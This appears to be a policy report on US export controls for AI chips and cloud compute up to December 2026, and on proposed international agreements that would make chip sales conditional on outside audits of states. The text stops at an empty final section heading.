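# Whether restrictions on buyers of AI compute can reach states that refuse external audit

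## The question and how AI compute is supplied

AI compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models. They get it by buying specialised chips or renting time on chips in someone else's data center. Nearly all of the most advanced chips depend on a few firms in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan, so the governments of those countries can decide who may buy them and on what terms.

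Suppose a government wants 100,000 such chips for a national data center but will not admit foreign inspectors. The seller's government could make inspection a condition of the sale. The buyer might then agree to inspection, or it might walk away and have to build an uninspected data center with whatever chips it can find elsewhere. Terms of sale can limit what the buyer builds without winning its consent to inspection, so evidence about one of these results is weak evidence about the other.

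A buyer-side restriction makes the sale or rental of compute depend on who the buyer is or what the buyer agrees to. The United States wrote one in January 2026, when it opened case-by-case licensing for sales to China of the H200, a chip by the American designer Nvidia from the generation before its Blackwell line. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) lists the terms: shipments to China may not exceed half of equivalent shipments within the United States, the chips must first pass through a US testing laboratory, and the license holder must document who ends up using them. Such rules were originally meant to limit access to compute, not to secure inspections. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*, the stated aims since 2018 have been to restrict China's access to advanced chips, the means of making them, and the computing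 and AI applications that run on them.

An external audit is an examination by a body the examined party does not control. Auditors could examine three different things, and a state might well accept an audit of one but refuse an audit of another.

A chip audit establishes how many chips a buyer holds and where they are. Nvidia has developed software that can indicate which country some of its chips are operating in. Tang and Tran say early location-checking prototypes are precise to within a few hundred miles, which is enough to detect that a chip is on the wrong continent but leaves real doubt about which country it is in when it is near a border. A regulator who compared such readings with sales records would be carrying out a chip audit.

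A use audit examines who uses the chips and for what workloads. The H200 licenses include part of one, since applicants must disclose prospective remote users. The rule, as published in the Federal Register, also requires the final recipient to run know-your-customer checks (on who a customer is and who owns it) to prevent unauthorized remote use of the chips. The recipient runs these checks itself, so they amount to an external audit only if an outside body gets the records and can test them.

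A development audit examines a developer's AI models and safeguards. An outside evaluator might test how well an unreleased model can break into computer networks, then check how well the developer protects the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that a thief would need to copy the model. The evaluator could not learn either of these things from a count of the developer's chips, even a perfect one.

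In this report, a refusing state is one that does not let outside bodies audit AI work on its territory or by its firms. How much a compute seller's terms influence such a state depends first on whether it can buy from another seller.

### From lithography to rented compute

Chipmaking starts with lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. Chipmakers generally use extreme ultraviolet light for chips below 7 nanometers (now more the name of a manufacturing generation than a measurement), and the Dutch firm ASML is the only supplier of the machines. According to an undated MacroPolo survey of the industry, each machine costs more than $150 million and takes 18 months to build. Japan is strong in materials. Its firms supply more than 90% of photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings that lithography requires, according to Closelooknet's *Who Owns the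 AI Chip Buildout?* (2026), an anonymous analysis whose figures call for some caution.

AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies that sit next to the processor and feed it data. Only SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make it. The two Korean firms have most of the market, though estimates of their share differ. AGI Tracks' *Compute Substrate*, another anonymous source, gives SK Hynix about 50%, Samsung 28% and Micron 22% of 2026 output measured in bits, while Closelooknet gives the two Korean firms about 88% between them. Supply is tight enough that customers have reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware.

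American firms lead in AI chip design. Nvidia accounts for about 80% of AI chips, according to the anonymous site penchan.co. Its largest rivals are Google, AMD and Amazon. Two other American companies, Cadence and Synopsys, supply much of the software engineers use to lay out circuits.

US regulators score a finished design by its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

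The measure includes bit length because a chip can usually do more operations per second on shorter numbers. A chip that performs 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second scores 16,000, and so does one that performs 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations. Nvidia's H100 also scores about 16,000, based on The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which cites TechCrunch and equates 12 million TPP with about 750 H100 or H200 chips. The 100,000 chips in the imagined national data center would then total 1.6 billion TPP. Scores add up across chips, so the measure is useful for setting a limit on a whole data center. But it doesn't account for memory or the links between chips, so the H200 has the same score as the H100 despite its larger and faster memory.

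The designers send their plans to foundries, factories that make chips for other companies. According to Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints*, the Taiwanese foundry TSMC does about 90% of the world's advanced fabrication. MacroPolo says Samsung is the only other firm that can make chips at 5 nanometers and below at scale, and that China's SMIC is at 7 nanometers.

Packaging then joins the processor and its high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on a single base. The leading AI chips use TSMC's packaging process, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used more than 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and more than 90% of its HBM supply by value, but only about 12% of advanced processor wafers. Phones, personal computers and networking equipment also use those wafers. A restriction on HBM or CoWoS would therefore affect AI almost exclusively,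 whereas one on advanced wafers in general would also affect the phone industry.

CoWoS capacity grew from roughly 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025, according to industry figures that Epoch AI uses. Creative Strategies' *Masters of the Supply Chain* reports that TSMC forecasts 140,000 by the end of 2026 and that Nvidia has secured about half of that year's output. Scarcity helps a seller impose terms, because another customer will take the chips if the first refuses them. This advantage may be shrinking. Cortex Advisory, citing the market researcher TrendForce, projects that the shortfall in CoWoS capacity will narrow from about 20% of demand to about 10% by the end of 2026.

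In Epoch AI's model, foundries make the processor dies about 16 weeks before a chip ships and package them about 8 weeks before. If a foundry stopped taking a customer's orders, that customer could still receive chips for about four months, unless a government also blocked the finished chips.

Server makers, among them Foxconn and Quanta in Taiwan and Dell and Supermicro in the United States, build the chips into machines for data centers. Many data center owners then rent out the capacity. Using chips over a network, without taking possession of them, is called remote access. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are prominent in this business, but newcomers can grow quickly. Speedmatrix, the Malaysian subsidiary of a Singapore cloud company called Megaspeed, had assets of about $2.14 billion at the end of 2024, according to the news report *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to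 Nvidia scandal* (2026). The supply chain is therefore most concentrated upstream, in lithography, memory, fabrication and packaging, and the chips pass into many more hands afterwards. Renting makes continuing control easier. Tang and Tran point out that cloud providers already meter usage for billing and can in principle cut a customer off at any moment, while the seller of a chip ordinarily cannot do this after delivery.

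### How US law follows a chip abroad

Most of these steps take place outside the United States. The firms that carry them out are chiefly from the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Their home states form a supplier coalition to the extent that they act together. American rules have the longest reach, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers them.

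The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which attach to goods and still apply after the goods leave the United States. BIS counts all items of US origin as subject to the EAR "wherever located", along with some foreign-made goods that contain controlled American parts. An exporter may need a license for the first shipment, and a foreign owner may need one to send the goods on to another country, which the regulations call a reexport. A Malaysian company that wants to sell American chips in a neighbouring country therefore has to check US law, even if no American takes part in the deal.

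The United States can control chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan, even though they may contain no American parts, through the foreign direct product rule, which extends export controls to foreign-made goods produced with US technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* sets out two tests. An item meets the first if it is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant in which a "major component" is itself such a product. A major component is any equipment essential to production, including testing equipment, so a single indispensable machine built on American technology can be enough for a foundry's output to meet this test. The second test concerns the item's destination, recipient or end use. An item that meets both tests is subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), but many sales of such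 items do not need a license, so the seller must check whether a particular sale does.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has widened the foreign direct product rule in stages. Learn Export Compliance's *Understanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule* describes how the agency extended a version devised for the Chinese telecommunications firm Huawei to Chinese organisations in advanced computing in 2022, and created separate versions for Russia and Belarus the same year. In December 2024 BIS added versions for chipmaking equipment and new controls on high-bandwidth memory, which moved the restrictions further up the supply chain. The rule for advanced computing chips once applied only where the seller knew that the chips were bound for China or Macau. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that it now applies worldwide and still covers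 a chip after a foreign manufacturer has built it into a server. BIS also claims authority over chips that Chinese companies design. Wiley Rein's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Guidance* (2025) summarises guidance in which the agency called advanced Chinese chips likely subject to the Export Administration Regulations, wherever they were produced.

These claims have much more force against some companies than others. If TSMC ignored BIS, it would risk losing the American machines, software, spare parts and customers it needs. A Chinese chip designer that BIS has already cut off has much less to lose.

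Two other tools depend on the buyer. The first, an end-use control, requires a license because of what someone will do with an item, wherever it is sent. One such control covers goods for supercomputers in China. In November 2026, BIS extended the method to data centers abroad that give restricted companies remote access to large amounts of compute. BIS had earlier advised that this service was outside the EAR, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). (Official US texts of this period use "super intelligence", or SI, where most people would write AI.) The second tool depends on the buyer's nationality. Sellers need a license to supply advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed destinations, even if the subsidiary that receives them is somewhere else. Greenberg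 Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* dates that requirement to November 2023. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026), which covers the new rule, counts 22 countries in the group, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

The Entity List restricts sales to specific, named parties. On November 23, 2026, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other firms in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, citing a risk that they would divert chips to unauthorized users. Sellers now need a license to supply them. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Alibaba says the listing of its Singapore subsidiary, one of the seven firms, is an error.

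The reach of the Megaspeed listing is disputed. Some entries on the list carry a footnote that extends the restrictions to foreign-made goods. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* describes a 2023 case in which foundries began to need a BIS license to deliver chips to certain Chinese designers. Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban* reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, noticed that the Megaspeed entries had no such footnote. BIS replied that supplying Megaspeed with any advanced AI chip is unlawful wherever the chip was made. BIS is probably right about AI chips, since the foreign direct product rule for them is now worldwide, but the missing footnote could still matter for less powerful foreign-made components.

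All these tools let BIS forbid a sale, so BIS can also ask for something in return for allowing one, such as an audit. The tools do not give American officials a right to enter a data center on foreign soil, because the host government decides whether they have that right.

### Three kinds of refusing state

Most countries have no advanced foundry and depend wholly on chips they import or rent. A condition on sale should affect these countries most, because one that refuses inspection loses its supply if the suppliers hold to their terms. But it can look for a supplier that requires less, or for a transit state, a third country through which chips or rented compute reach a restricted buyer. The outcome then depends at least as much on what other governments do as on the refusing state's own resolve.

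China can meet only part of its demand for AI chips with domestic production. Tang and Tran cite estimates that the January 2026 policy would let Chinese buyers acquire just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were expected to make that year. Imports on that scale would matter a great deal to Chinese developers, but Beijing has reportedly made some import approvals conditional on purchases of domestic chips. Tang and Tran also warn that each added layer of monitoring can shorten how long China relies on American hardware. For a state in this position, a condition strict enough to be useful may also speed up the search for a substitute, and how much the condition achieves depends largely on how long that search takes.

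A state that refuses external audit could also be a supplier. If the United States turned away foreign inspectors, its export rules would not help get them admitted. Other suppliers would have some leverage in principle, because Nvidia cannot deliver its best chips without Taiwanese foundries, Dutch lithography machines and memory that comes mostly from Korea. To use this leverage, Taiwan or the Netherlands would have to threaten a country whose technology their own chip industries need. The United States is also Taiwan's main source of arms.

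## Conditions attached to chips and cloud compute by December 2026

By December 2026, the United States had a 2023 ownership test for chip buyers, terms for selling H200s to China, and a new rule on remote access. None of them required a buyer to admit an outside auditor. The remote access rule came closest, because a data center that refused to disclose its customers could lose its supply of chips.

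### The road to a rule BIS never enforced

BIS released its first broad controls on AI chips on October 7, 2022 (BIS, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). They applied mainly to China and Macau. A year later BIS tightened the performance limits and added destinations, because it had seen Chinese buyers obtain restricted goods through third countries. The additions included Vietnam, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Egypt and Saudi Arabia (Mondaq, *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, 2023). The 2023 rule also introduced the ownership test, which covers chips "for an entity" with its headquarters or parent in an arms-embargoed country. Lawyers and BIS now disagree about how much "for an entity" covers.

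These rules sorted buyers by location and ownership. BIS's October 2024 rule, *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization*, was closer to a bargain. It extended an existing program, under which BIS approves foreign buyers in advance, to data centers in specified countries.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have built this approach into a worldwide system. It would have required a license to send advanced chips to any country, with 18 countries in a favored top tier. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* describes two approvals for data center operators. Holders of a "universal" approval could build in several countries, subject to limits on where they put their computing power, and holders of a "national" approval had to stay within a chip allocation for each country. Both approvals came with access and security terms. The regulations,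 as reproduced by CustomsMobile, required universal holders to notify BIS 60 days before moving chips between countries. Other terms dealt with staff who worked for listed parties or for the governments of embargoed countries. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney quote a provision that BIS was to weigh "the security requirements agreed to by the recipient" when deciding on exports.

The rule also placed export controls on the weights of some advanced closed AI models, meaning those whose developers do not publish the weights.

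Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply. Shortly before then, amid protests from industry and US partners, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. The November 2026 rule formally rescinded it, along with the control on weights and the approval program for data centers. The older general program for approved buyers remains, and its criteria have long included agreement to on-site reviews by US officials. But buyers choose whether to apply for that status, so the reviews are not a condition of chip sales in general.

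The decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule left companies unsure whether the older ownership test had also lapsed. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau Headquartered* (2026) explains that it had not, because the test predated the rule. BIS (2026) took this position in the guidance it issued on May 31.

### H200 sales to China

BIS ordinarily reviews applications to sell advanced chips to China under a presumption of denial, meaning it expects to refuse them. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published on January 15, moved some chips to case-by-case review. A chip qualifies if its TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The bandwidth limit covers memory, which TPP does not account for. Nvidia's H200 (about 15,800 TPP) and AMD's MI325X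 (about 20,900) qualify, but Nvidia's newer B200 (about 36,000) does not.

An applicant must then meet conditions on supply, testing and use.

The supply conditions protect American customers. The exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay US orders or divert foundry capacity from similar or better chips, according to Policy Risk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*, a machine-written summary. The volume limit is half of US shipments, so if Nvidia delivered 800,000 H200s to American users, it could send at most 400,000 to China and Macau.

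The US testing laboratory checks that the chips have the capabilities described in the application. It can't be controlled by a company from an embargoed country, and it must satisfy conflict-of-interest rules. Pillsbury notes that the laboratory may choose a representative sample from each batch to test. No other part of the current American rules has an independent body examine the hardware. But the laboratory tests the chips before the buyer receives them, so a government that refuses foreign inspectors can agree to the test without admitting any.

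The conditions on use cover more of the buyer's operations. The application must describe the recipient's physical security, intended remote users and customer checks. BIS learns from this whom the recipient expects to serve, but not who actually logs in.

The rule treats Chinese companies abroad more harshly than Chinese companies at home. According to the Federal Register text, BIS kept the presumption of denial for buyers outside the embargoed countries if their headquarters or parent company is in one. So a firm in Shanghai can apply for H200s under the new terms, but its subsidiary in Frankfurt should expect a refusal.

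In March 2026, US officials drafted a broader scheme that would have made very large chip orders conditional on investment, assurances and possible site visits. Site visits would have been closer to an external audit than anything in the H200 rule. The draft never took effect. BIS did not replace the AI Diffusion Rule until November, and National Law Review's detailed account of the new rule contains no requirement for investment or site visits.

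### The remote access rule, step by step

By the mid-2020s, Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could apparently still rent them. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, and National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) attributes this largely to data centers built to sell computing power to China. BIS (2026) said its new rule was meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions in this way. The rule took effect on November 19, 2026 as an interim final rule, which binds companies while BIS collects comments. The comment period runs until January 19, 2027.

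The central provision is an end-use control on data centers outside the United States. A seller needs a license to supply advanced chips, or servers containing them, if it knows they are going to a data center that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Country Group D:5 or Macau. BIS reviews applications case by case.

Suppose an operator in Norway owns 20,000 H100s and rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese company. Those 1,000 chips total about 15.8 million TPP, so the operator needs a license for its next order from Nvidia, even though the Chinese company uses only 5% of the site. The operator would still need a license if it rented 500 chips to each of two Chinese companies, because BIS adds together the access that all such companies receive.

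BIS also adds up access across "linked data centers", which are separate sites that share resources and workloads as a single whole, so splitting the chips between two buildings would not help. A digital connection is enough for sites to count as linked. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest. By the same logic, a Chinese company could rent just under 12 million TPP from each of several unconnected operators. It would have trouble combining these into one large training run, which would require linking them, but it could use them for smaller runs or to serve finished models.

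The rule also covers indirect access. Suppose the Norwegian operator rents its chips to a French developer, which uses them to train a model for a Chinese company. BIS treats that as access "for" the Chinese company if the seller has reason to know about it. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes a passage from the rule's preamble that also covers customers who provide models to a company from an embargoed country. Read literally, the passage could affect a European developer that merely sells a model in China, though BIS has not yet shown how broadly it will apply it.

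Much depends on what the seller knows. Under US export rules, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable. To show that it lacked knowledge, a seller must obtain information about the data center's know-your-customer checks, including whether people or companies from embargoed countries directly or indirectly own or control any of its customers. If the data center cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use. The seller must then resolve the doubt or apply for a license.

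This presumption is the closest the rule comes to trading compute for openness. A data center that keeps its customer list secret puts its own supply at risk, even if it has no Chinese customers. Because the presumption also covers operators that are "unable" to disclose customer records, an operator whose government forbids disclosure seems to be no better off than one that refuses. A refusing state's secrecy laws could therefore reduce its data centers' supply of chips. But the operator has to disclose only limited information, and it goes to the seller, which must be able to pass it on to BIS. The rule does not require an independent examiner to check whether the information is true.

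The obligations continue after delivery. If the Norwegian operator had no Chinese customers when it bought its chips but takes some on a year later, BIS treats the change of use as a "transfer (in-country)", which is regulated even though the chips have not moved. The operator itself then needs a license. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that sellers who ship without a license must warn recipients of this requirement.

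Data centers that were already providing this much computing power to such companies must obtain a license within 90 days, by about February 17, 2027. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions".

The BIS rule has two notable gaps. It exempts computing power that a data center provides only for commercial recommender systems, the software that ranks products or content for users, if someone files a report on the arrangement. Systems that generate new content don't qualify. The rule also does not by its terms cover a Chinese company that rents chips in an American data center, because those chips have never left the country. An American cloud company's data centers abroad don't get this exemption.

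### New license destinations

The rule also requires a license for advanced chips sent to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the use. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these countries higher than normal. Officials can add countries later, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes.

Companies with a US headquarters or ultimate parent don't need a license if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. These list the parties and their parents, the destination, any additional end users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. So a Malaysian cloud company needs a license for a shipment that Microsoft could receive in Malaysia without one. The reports give BIS a running record of how many chips American companies have received in the five countries, which would be a useful starting point for an auditor, but they don't establish that the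 chips are still there.

Holland & Knight lists the UAE as a sixth new destination, with an exception for certain preapproved entities, whereas Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) and most other accounts list only five. They probably omit the UAE because its license requirement is older. BIS extended its chip controls to the UAE in 2023, and according to Morrison Foerster the new rule restores earlier license requirements for Country Groups D:1, D:4 (which includes the UAE) and D:5. The exception for preapproved entities may still be new. Either way, an Emirati buyer without preapproval should expect to need a license.

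For the five countries, BIS will consider how effective the destination's own export controls are and how well its government cooperates on enforcement, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). A buyer's chances therefore depend partly on its government's conduct, which gives the government a reason to cooperate. The Vanguard USA reports that Commerce will also watch for countries that tolerate evasion and could respond with import restrictions or Entity List designations. Both the reward and the threat depend on whether a government helps keep chips from China. A government could satisfy BIS by doing so and still refuse every outside inspection of its own AI work.

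The rule also covers chips that Chinese companies design and have made abroad. Foundries and packaging companies now need a license to transfer certain advanced chips if BIS has not approved or authorized the designer. Only designers from Taiwan and a list of mostly allied countries can obtain authorized status, which Holland & Knight point out excludes Israeli companies unless BIS has already approved them. Without these limits, a buyer in a state that refuses audits could avoid the conditions on Nvidia's products by having its own chip designs made abroad.

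### How much computing power stays below the threshold

BIS did not say what 12 million TPP means in hardware. National Law Review puts an H100 or H200 at 15,832 TPP, which gives:

12,000,000 TPP ÷ 15,832 TPP per chip ≈ 758 chips

That is 95 servers of eight chips each. With Nvidia's newer hardware, 334 B200s or five 72-chip GB200 racks would exceed the limit. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer buy 26.9 million TPP a year without a license, more than twice the new limit, which applies to rented access rather than purchases.

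TPP is a measure of speed, so the amount of training that fits under the threshold depends on how long the customer rents. Most large training runs have used 16-bit arithmetic. Dividing by the bit length gives the peak number of operations per second:

12,000,000 TPP ÷ 16 bits = 750,000 trillion operations per second, or 7.5 × 10^17

Chips spend part of their time waiting for data. Meta reported that it got 38% to 43% of peak speed when it trained Llama 3.1, its largest open model of 2024. At 40%, a year of continuous use yields:

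7.5 × 10^17 × 0.40 × 31,536,000 seconds ≈ 9.5 × 10^24 operations

Meta reports that training Llama 3.1 took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which would take about four years at this rate. The AI Diffusion Rule's control on model weights started at 10^26 operations, which would take over a decade. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26, or more than 50 years at this rate. Frontier training runs in 2026 were probably larger still. A Chinese company therefore could not train a frontier model in a reasonable time using only the compute that one operator may rent to it without a license.

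It could still train a good model. DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, was competitive with leading models when it came out in December 2024. DeepSeek reported that training it took 2.79 million chip-hours on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. That is about five months on 758 such chips. The figure leaves out earlier research and failed experiments, so the full project would have taken longer. DeepSeek also did much of the training in 8-bit arithmetic. Since a chip can do about twice as many operations per second at half the bit length, 8-bit training could raise the yearly total to nearly 1.9 × 10^25.

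I therefore expect the threshold to limit the scale of training much more than it limits useful work in general, including fine-tuning, experiments and serving models to customers.

### The dispute over legal authority

BIS's power over the hardware is well established, but its power over renting that hardware out is much less clear. Its earlier advice, issued in 2009 and reaffirmed in 2014, was that the export regulations did not cover the rental service, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

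BIS also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it explicit power to control remote access through cloud services. The House of Representatives passed the bill by an overwhelming majority in mid-January 2026 (Li 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*), but it had not become law when BIS issued the rule. WilmerHale infers that BIS once thought it needed the statute, and notes that the rule does not identify which existing prohibition the 90-day licenses would lift.

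BIS's best answer is that the license requirement applies to exports, reexports and transfers of chips, all of which it may regulate, and that the rental only determines when a license is needed. This works well for a new shipment but is more strained for chips that have sat in the same data center for two years, where BIS has to call a new rental contract a "transfer".

Even if a court rejected that reading, BIS could refuse to license new chips for the operator. This is a serious threat because data centers often replace and add hardware. The legal doubt therefore weakens BIS's control over installed chips more than its leverage over operators that want to keep growing.

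BIS also maintains that the 2023 phrase "for an entity" always covered chips bought on behalf of a company from an embargoed country, including when such a company was the exclusive or primary remote user of a data center (primary means using more than 50% of the total computing power). Under the rule, companies that broke this requirement "should submit a voluntary self-disclosure".

The 50% test and the 12 million TPP threshold catch different data centers. An operator that rents all of its 500 H100s to one Chinese company is below the threshold, at about 7.9 million TPP, but fails the 50% test. The Norwegian operator above is over the threshold, although its Chinese customer uses only 5% of its chips.

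Many lawyers had understood the law differently. In 2025, National Law Review's *Throwing Away Toaster* concluded that no US export control would restrict providing cloud computing once the AI Diffusion Rule was gone. BIS's statements give this view some support. In May 2025, BIS called training models for Chinese companies a red flag for possible weapons or military-intelligence uses, which is narrower than a general ban on majority rentals. Its May 2026 guidance stated that bona fide data center operators who otherwise complied with the regulations did not have to halt their ongoing activities. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about earlier deployments "significant but contestable".

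BIS has a fair case if a data center was built for a single Chinese tenant and the seller knew it, since those chips were "for" the tenant in an ordinary sense. Its case is weaker if the operator built the site for the general market and a Chinese customer gradually came to use most of it.

### Which audits the conditions require

None of these conditions requires a development audit. The AI Diffusion Rule's control on model weights, which BIS has rescinded, applied to models directly, but it governed where developers could send the weights. The recommender exemption depends on what kind of system a customer runs, and the provision on indirect access depends on who a model is for. Neither requires anyone to test what a model can do or how well its developer protects it.

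This is a little surprising given the dangers BIS cites, which according to Greenberg Traurig include faster development of weapons of mass destruction and sophisticated cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. An evaluator could test whether a model helps with either, but BIS instead limits computing power by the customer's nationality. A company of another nationality could train a model with the same capabilities without facing that limit.

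BIS could still require an audit in an individual license, since it reviews applications case by case and does not usually publish the terms. The table covers only the text of the rules and the draft. "Partial" means someone must supply information an auditor could use, but no outside body has to verify it at the buyer's site.

| Condition | Status in December 2026 | Chip audit | Use audit | Development audit |
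|---|---|---|---|---|
| License for buyers with a headquarters or parent in an embargoed country | In force | No | No | No |
| H200 terms for China | In force | Partial: a US laboratory tests chips before shipment | Partial: the exporter lists remote users and the recipient screens them | No |
| Remote access control on foreign data centers | In force | No | Partial: operators disclose their customer checks to sellers | No |
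| License for five countries, with monthly reports for US-owned recipients | In force | Partial: suppliers report quantities and destinations | Partial: suppliers name end users | No |
| AI Diffusion Rule terms for approved data centers | Rescinded, never enforced | Partial: operators give notice of transfers between countries | Partial: access and security terms | No |
| March 2026 draft for very large orders | Never in force | Possible, through site visits | Possible, through site visits | None known |

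## The case for trading compute for audits

Several researchers have proposed international agreements that would go further than the American rules by making chip sales conditional on outside inspection. They argue that a state needs a large and regular supply of advanced chips to stay near the front of AI, and that only a handful of countries can provide it. If those countries sold only to states that accept inspection, most states would accept it, because going without chips would harm them more than letting inspectors in.

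Chips suit this purpose better than most goods. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that each good under nuclear suppliers' export controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three. Chips are also hard to stockpile. A state that bought 100,000 of them and then expelled the inspectors would keep a working data center, but it would fall behind as new generations came out, so the supplier can make every new order conditional on audits.

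A cut-off would also do little damage outside AI, since a state that lost access to AI chips could still buy phones and laptops. Belfield and his co-authors estimated that state-of-the-art AI chips were less than 1% of all chips below 7 nanometers by number, though their share of factory capacity is higher because they are unusually large.

### What the proposals offer and withhold

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), the earliest of the four main proposals, borrows from aviation. It proposed an International AI Organization that would certify states rather than companies. The organization would agree minimum standards with national regulators, then check whether each state had adopted them in law and could enforce them. One possible standard would require a license for any model trained with more than 10^24 operations and for any data center with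 more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Members could refuse to export chips to uncertified states and to import goods whose supply chains include those states' AI.

In aviation, a UN agency audits how well each state oversees its airlines, but it leaves punishment to its members. If a country falls short, the US can ban its airlines. American officials also inspect foreign airports that send flights to the US, so countries may accept foreign inspectors in exchange for access to a market. But an airport has fewer secrets to protect than an AI developer, and an airline that wants to fly to New York has no substitute for American permission.

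Certification would also be a fairly unintrusive form of audit. The organization would examine the national regulator, which would examine the companies, so fewer trade secrets would leave the country. A small state could ask the organization to monitor its companies directly and save the cost of building its own agency. However, outsiders would usually have to trust the national regulator's account of what a company's models can do, and the proposal leaves out military AI.

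O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, emphasizes rewards more. Member states would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits, and use controls on chips and cloud computing to stop non-members from undercutting them. Experts from a central body and from other member states would check compliance. A state that failed these checks would risk expulsion and losing access to frontier hardware and software.

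The benefits might include subsidized access to AI models, computing capacity to run them, or cash. O'Keefe warns that a state could collect shared chips or model weights, then leave the agreement and keep them. Services that the provider can stop are therefore safer to offer than assets the recipient can keep.

Belfield's design has two parts, which he models on the International Atomic Energy Agency and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. An International AI Agency would set safeguards and monitor compliance. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, members would not export large quantities of state-of-the-art chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant. A state that later came into compliance could regain access.

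Belfield would phase this in gradually. Suppliers would first record every advanced chip in a registry, which could start with reports from only six companies. They would then track who is responsible for each chip, add security features to the hardware, and finally withhold chips from states outside the agency. Monitoring would start with published documents and remote checks, and might eventually include inspections of randomly chosen racks in the largest data centers. Belfield thinks the agency is more likely to begin among US allies, without China. In that case the first difficult outsiders might be big chip importers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes a similar bargain, in which signatories get technical support and non-signatories lose access to high-end hardware.

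The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers think superintelligence could cause human extinction, has published a much stricter plan. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and put the US and China in charge of the agreement. Only members could own or operate AI chips that might lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. Chip sales between members would carry a presumption of approval. Sales of chipmaking equipment would need the consensus of the agreement's Executive Council, which would consider the risk that the buyer would divert the equipment or withdraw from the agreement.

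Non-members would get neither. If they pursued superintelligence anyway, members would start with diplomatic pressure and economic sanctions, and could escalate to other ways of disrupting the work. A state that refused audits would therefore risk more than the loss of its chips.

Joining would also be more burdensome. Members would have to keep any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s in a declared, monitored facility. That limit is about 1/47 of the threshold in the American remote access rule. For training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, American and Chinese inspectors would have to be present in person and give written approval. The plan provides for chip, use and development audits: members would register their chips, allow checks on what the chips are doing, and show the agreement's technical body their training code, data and models. But a member would also give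 up frontier training, one of the main reasons to want so many chips.

Some policy institutes in Washington favor looser bargains. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended that the US use chips as leverage for deals with geopolitical swing states. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) recommended continued partnerships with the UAE and Saudi Arabia on secure data centers, with safeguards to keep the two countries from overtaking the US in compute. So people who agree that chip sales should carry conditions may disagree about whether to require a safety audit.

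### Why a club needs a penalty

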